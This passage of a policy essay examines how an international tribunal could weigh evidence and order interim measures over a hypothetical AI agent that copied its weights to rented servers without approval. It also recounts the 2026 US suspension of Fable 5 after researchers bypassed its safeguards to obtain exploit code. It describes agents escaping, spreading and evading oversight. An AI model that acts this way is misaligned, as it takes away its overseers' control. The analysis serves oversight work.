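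Likewise, even if 99% of similar agents had escaped in similar tests, a tribunal should not find a breach without some evidence about this particular test. In the example case, the log extract provides it.

### A model finding

ICD 203 is a useful template for the text of a finding because it requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate facts from assumptions, consider other explanations, and identify what would change their judgement. The IPCC guidance adds a good method for group judgements, in which members write down their own estimates before they discuss the case. Otherwise they may settle on the first opinion they hear and become overconfident in it.

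The model below assumes that the engineer supplied the log extract.

| Part | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Claim | During an internal test on 1 March, the developer's agent copied its weights to rented servers in State A, and no person had approved this. The finding does not cover what the developer's managers or State B knew. |
| Standard | The tribunal has reasonable grounds to believe the claim. The evidence is not fully conclusive. |
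| Evidence | The files match a hash that the developer deposited before the test. In repeated tests at two laboratories, the agent sometimes copied itself without approval. A log extract attributes the transfer to the agent. The engineer who supplied it knows nothing more about the transfer, so the tribunal gives her account no additional weight. |
| Rival explanations | *A backup:* the developer has not named the engineer who made it or produced a request for it. *Theft:* the tribunal has seen no sign of a break-in but has not received the access records. *A forged extract:* the transfer time matches the hosting company's records, which the engineer could not see. |
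| Likelihood | The claim is likely to be true (about 67%). The files are almost certainly the agent's weights (98%). If they are, the agent is likely to have sent them (78%). If it did, it is very likely that no person approved (88%). |
| Confidence | Low. The finding depends heavily on one log extract, and priors between 0.5% and 10% would give overall probabilities between 33% and 92%. |
| Dissent | One of the five members puts the probability at 40%, because the engineer could have altered the extract without changing the transfer time. She would order an inspection but make no finding. |
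| What would change it | A backup request saved before the transfer, or a record of an engineer starting it, would probably reverse the finding. A complete log that confirmed the extract and matched a hash from the day of the test would strengthen it. |

If the complete log raised the likelihood ratio from 20 to 100, the probability would rise to about 91%. Without that log, the finding easily justifies an inspection but is a weak basis for sanctions, because the probability depends heavily on the prior.

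## Provisional findings and interim measures

While a tribunal waits for the developer's complete log, the developer may retrain the agent or lose records, and any escaped copies may spread. The tribunal can respond with interim measures, which are temporary, reversible orders issued before it settles the facts. It can also issue a provisional finding, an assessment of the evidence so far, which it can later revise.

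Ordinary legal timetables are too slow for AI. An agent could copy itself to a new server within hours, and a developer can change a disputed model within days. The Gambia sued Myanmar at the ICJ in November 2019. The court rejected Myanmar's preliminary objections in July 2022 and held hearings on the merits in January 2026 (Outlook India). It did not order Myanmar to make reparation, for example by letting refugees return safely, until its judgment in November 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide*, 2026).

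### The ICJ's test for provisional measures

The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures if it appears, at first sight, to have jurisdiction and if four other conditions hold, according to its summary of the Myanmar order (2020).

| Condition | In the example case |
|---|---|
| The rights claimed are plausible | The agreement arguably entitles State A to have State B prevent agents from copying themselves |
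| The measure has a link to those rights | An order to keep the test logs has one, while an order to withdraw the developer's other products does not |
| The matter is urgent | The developer's system deletes logs after 30 days |
| The harm would be irreparable | Nobody can restore deleted logs or remove a copy from a server they cannot find |

None of these conditions requires proof of a breach. In its order in *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2020), the International Court of Justice had only to decide whether the alleged acts could fall within the Genocide Convention. Myanmar argued for a stricter test because the charge was so grave. Under that test, The Gambia's claim would be plausible only if the evidence allowed no inference other than genocidal intent. The Gambia replied that this would mean deciding the whole case at the start, and the Court rejected Myanmar's argument.

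Urgency requires that harm could occur "at any moment" before the final decision, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The judges relied on UN fact-finding reports to conclude that the Rohingya were still in danger. Reports that could not prove genocide by themselves were therefore enough for an interim order.

The Court can act faster than it did for The Gambia. *The Court indicates provisional measures* (International Court of Justice, 2024) records that South Africa filed its case against Israel over Gaza on 29 December 2023 and obtained an order 28 days later. In 1999 the Court took one day and held no hearing before ordering the United States to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national. Arizona executed him that evening anyway. The Court ruled in 2001 that such orders are binding, but it has no police to enforce them.

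### Faster procedures

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Members are supposed to block a request only if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, so the accuser needs very little evidence.

A request is also a public accusation, which would embarrass the accuser if inspectors found nothing. That is probably one reason no state made a request in the Convention's first 25 years.

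Under the draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, an accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the treaty's Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, which would make it harder for an employee to walk out with logs.

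But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centres. The draft also sets no deadline for the Council to rule on a violation.

Under the draft treaty, any member state may take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. They are a last resort, and except in emergencies a state must first try measures such as sanctions. It must also publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. A state would not need the Council's consent to bomb a data centre, although it would need consent to inspect one. The Council reviews the action, but its review cannot undo the damage from a strike.

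Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines in their draft agreement are short enough that states will wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it believes its security requires it. That is realistic, and a good reason to make inspections easier to obtain than the draft does.

Under European Union law, a panel of independent scientists can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert is not a finding of breach, but the European Commission can respond to it by requesting documents or evaluating the model.

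### The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest example so far of an interim measure against an AI model is a US export control, which did not involve a red line. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cyber defenders. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

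The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The department's letter did not detail its concern, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had offered only "verbal evidence".

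David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same exploit code, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

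Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. If the result is right, the exploit code was weak evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. Anthropic also argued that every model on the market has narrow weaknesses of this kind. If so, finding one does little to distinguish a dangerous model from an acceptable one. Even if both arguments are right, the same technique might have worked for more harmful requests.

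There was little opportunity for review. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. No other agency reviewed the decision, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government did not initially publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government could have ended speculation about its motives by explaining the threat and what Anthropic had to do about it.

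When the letter became public, its legal basis looked weak. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although the order covered every foreign national. It also cited a law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology. A former Commerce Department adviser thought the letter was so poorly drafted that it might not have covered ordinary chatbot use, Gizmodo reported.

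The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but Fable 5 was still blocked (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

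By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Because the safeguards had changed, the end of the controls does not show who had been right on 12 June. According to Anthropic, government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. They could compare the two only because the old version still existed. A tribunal should therefore order the developer to save an unaltered copy of the agent before fixing anything.

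### Which measures are easiest to undo

The evidence needed for an interim measure should depend on how much harm the measure would do if the accusation proved false, just as other thresholds of proof vary with the response. Much of that harm lasts after the measure ends.

| Measure | What ending it restores | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Routine deletion | Storage costs, and privacy lost in the meantime |
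| Grant access | The developer's control of its systems | Secrets that inspectors have already seen |
| Restrict use | Customers' access | Lost sales and delayed work |
| Pause training | Training, from the last saved checkpoint | Time lost to competitors |

A tribunal could order the developer to preserve its records on little more than a specific, plausible accusation. Even preserving records can harm the developer. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate bypasses, and says the policy does real harm to its relations with customers. The order should therefore cover only the records of the disputed test.

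Access should come second only if it is narrow. A developer can restore a suspended service in a day, but it cannot undo what an inspector has learned about its training methods. Letting an expert check which account started the transfer is much less harmful than suspending a popular model, but letting State A's engineers browse the developer's servers could do more harm than the suspension.

Restrictions on use can also be narrow. For example, the tribunal could cut off the agent's internet access without restricting the developer's other products. A pause in training should normally come last, because it stops work that may be unrelated to the alleged escape. Deleting the model is not an interim measure because it is irreversible.

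The ICJ's provisional measures protect whatever rights the final judgment may recognise, including those of the accused. The tribunal should therefore give orders to State A too, requiring it to keep an exact copy of the rented servers' contents, sealed so that its engineers cannot run or study the weights.

### Limits on interim measures

An interim restriction should expire on a fixed date, perhaps after 14 days, unless the tribunal renews it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers fixed time limits for a whole treaty and finds them easy to verify and well supported by precedent. But developers may use the time to prepare to resume at full speed, and lobbyists can plan their efforts around the renewal vote. A developer could also refuse to cooperate and wait for the restriction to expire. The tribunal could prevent this by pausing the time limit while the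 developer withholds records. The duty to preserve records should last until the case ends.

Review has to be quick to be useful. Members who did not make the order could hear the developer within 72 hours, and the order should contain enough detail for the developer to respond. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale that would help with cases like Fable 5. It scores a bypass by how much capability the bypass adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The criteria are sensible, but regulators should not leave the scoring to companies whose models they may have to restrict.

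Compensation would discourage careless accusations. In England, a party that obtains an interim injunction normally has to promise to pay the other side's losses if the court later decides that it should not have granted the injunction. An AI developer that rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each would lose about $8.6 million in rent alone during an 18-day pause. Poor states could not risk such a bill, so a common fund should pay unless the accuser acted in bad faith.

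Nobody should treat an interim measure as a sign of guilt. In 2017 the ICJ ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, a body that represents Crimean Tatars. In 2024 it found that Ukraine had not proved the ban on the Mejlis was racial discrimination, but that Russia had breached the 2017 order by keeping the ban.

### Too lasting or too late

Critics fear that interim measures will become permanent. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Expiry dates are therefore not enough if renewal is easy. A tribunal should have to identify new evidence each time it renews a restriction, or explain who prevented it from getting any.

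The Fable 5 order ended quickly but had lasting effects. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, and Bove notes that the government could still shut the models down again. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An expiry date can end a formal order but not this kind of informal pressure, so a tribunal should publish any promise a developer makes in return for relief.

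For escaped agents, the stronger objection is the opposite one, that interim measures come too late. If the number of copies doubles every two days, one copy becomes about three in the three days the US government took to act on Fable 5, and 16,384 in the 28 days the ICJ took to order measures over Gaza. An order can also fail even if it arrives in time. Myanmar, for example, breached the order to preserve evidence.

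No tribunal can act fast enough to contain an agent that spreads like this. An AI agreement should instead require developers and hosting companies to isolate suspected copies as soon as they detect them, without waiting for an accusation. Within hours, a duty officer at the inspectorate could order that records be preserved, subject to review by a panel. The tribunal would then have time to hear evidence from both sides before deciding on more harmful measures, such as a pause in training.
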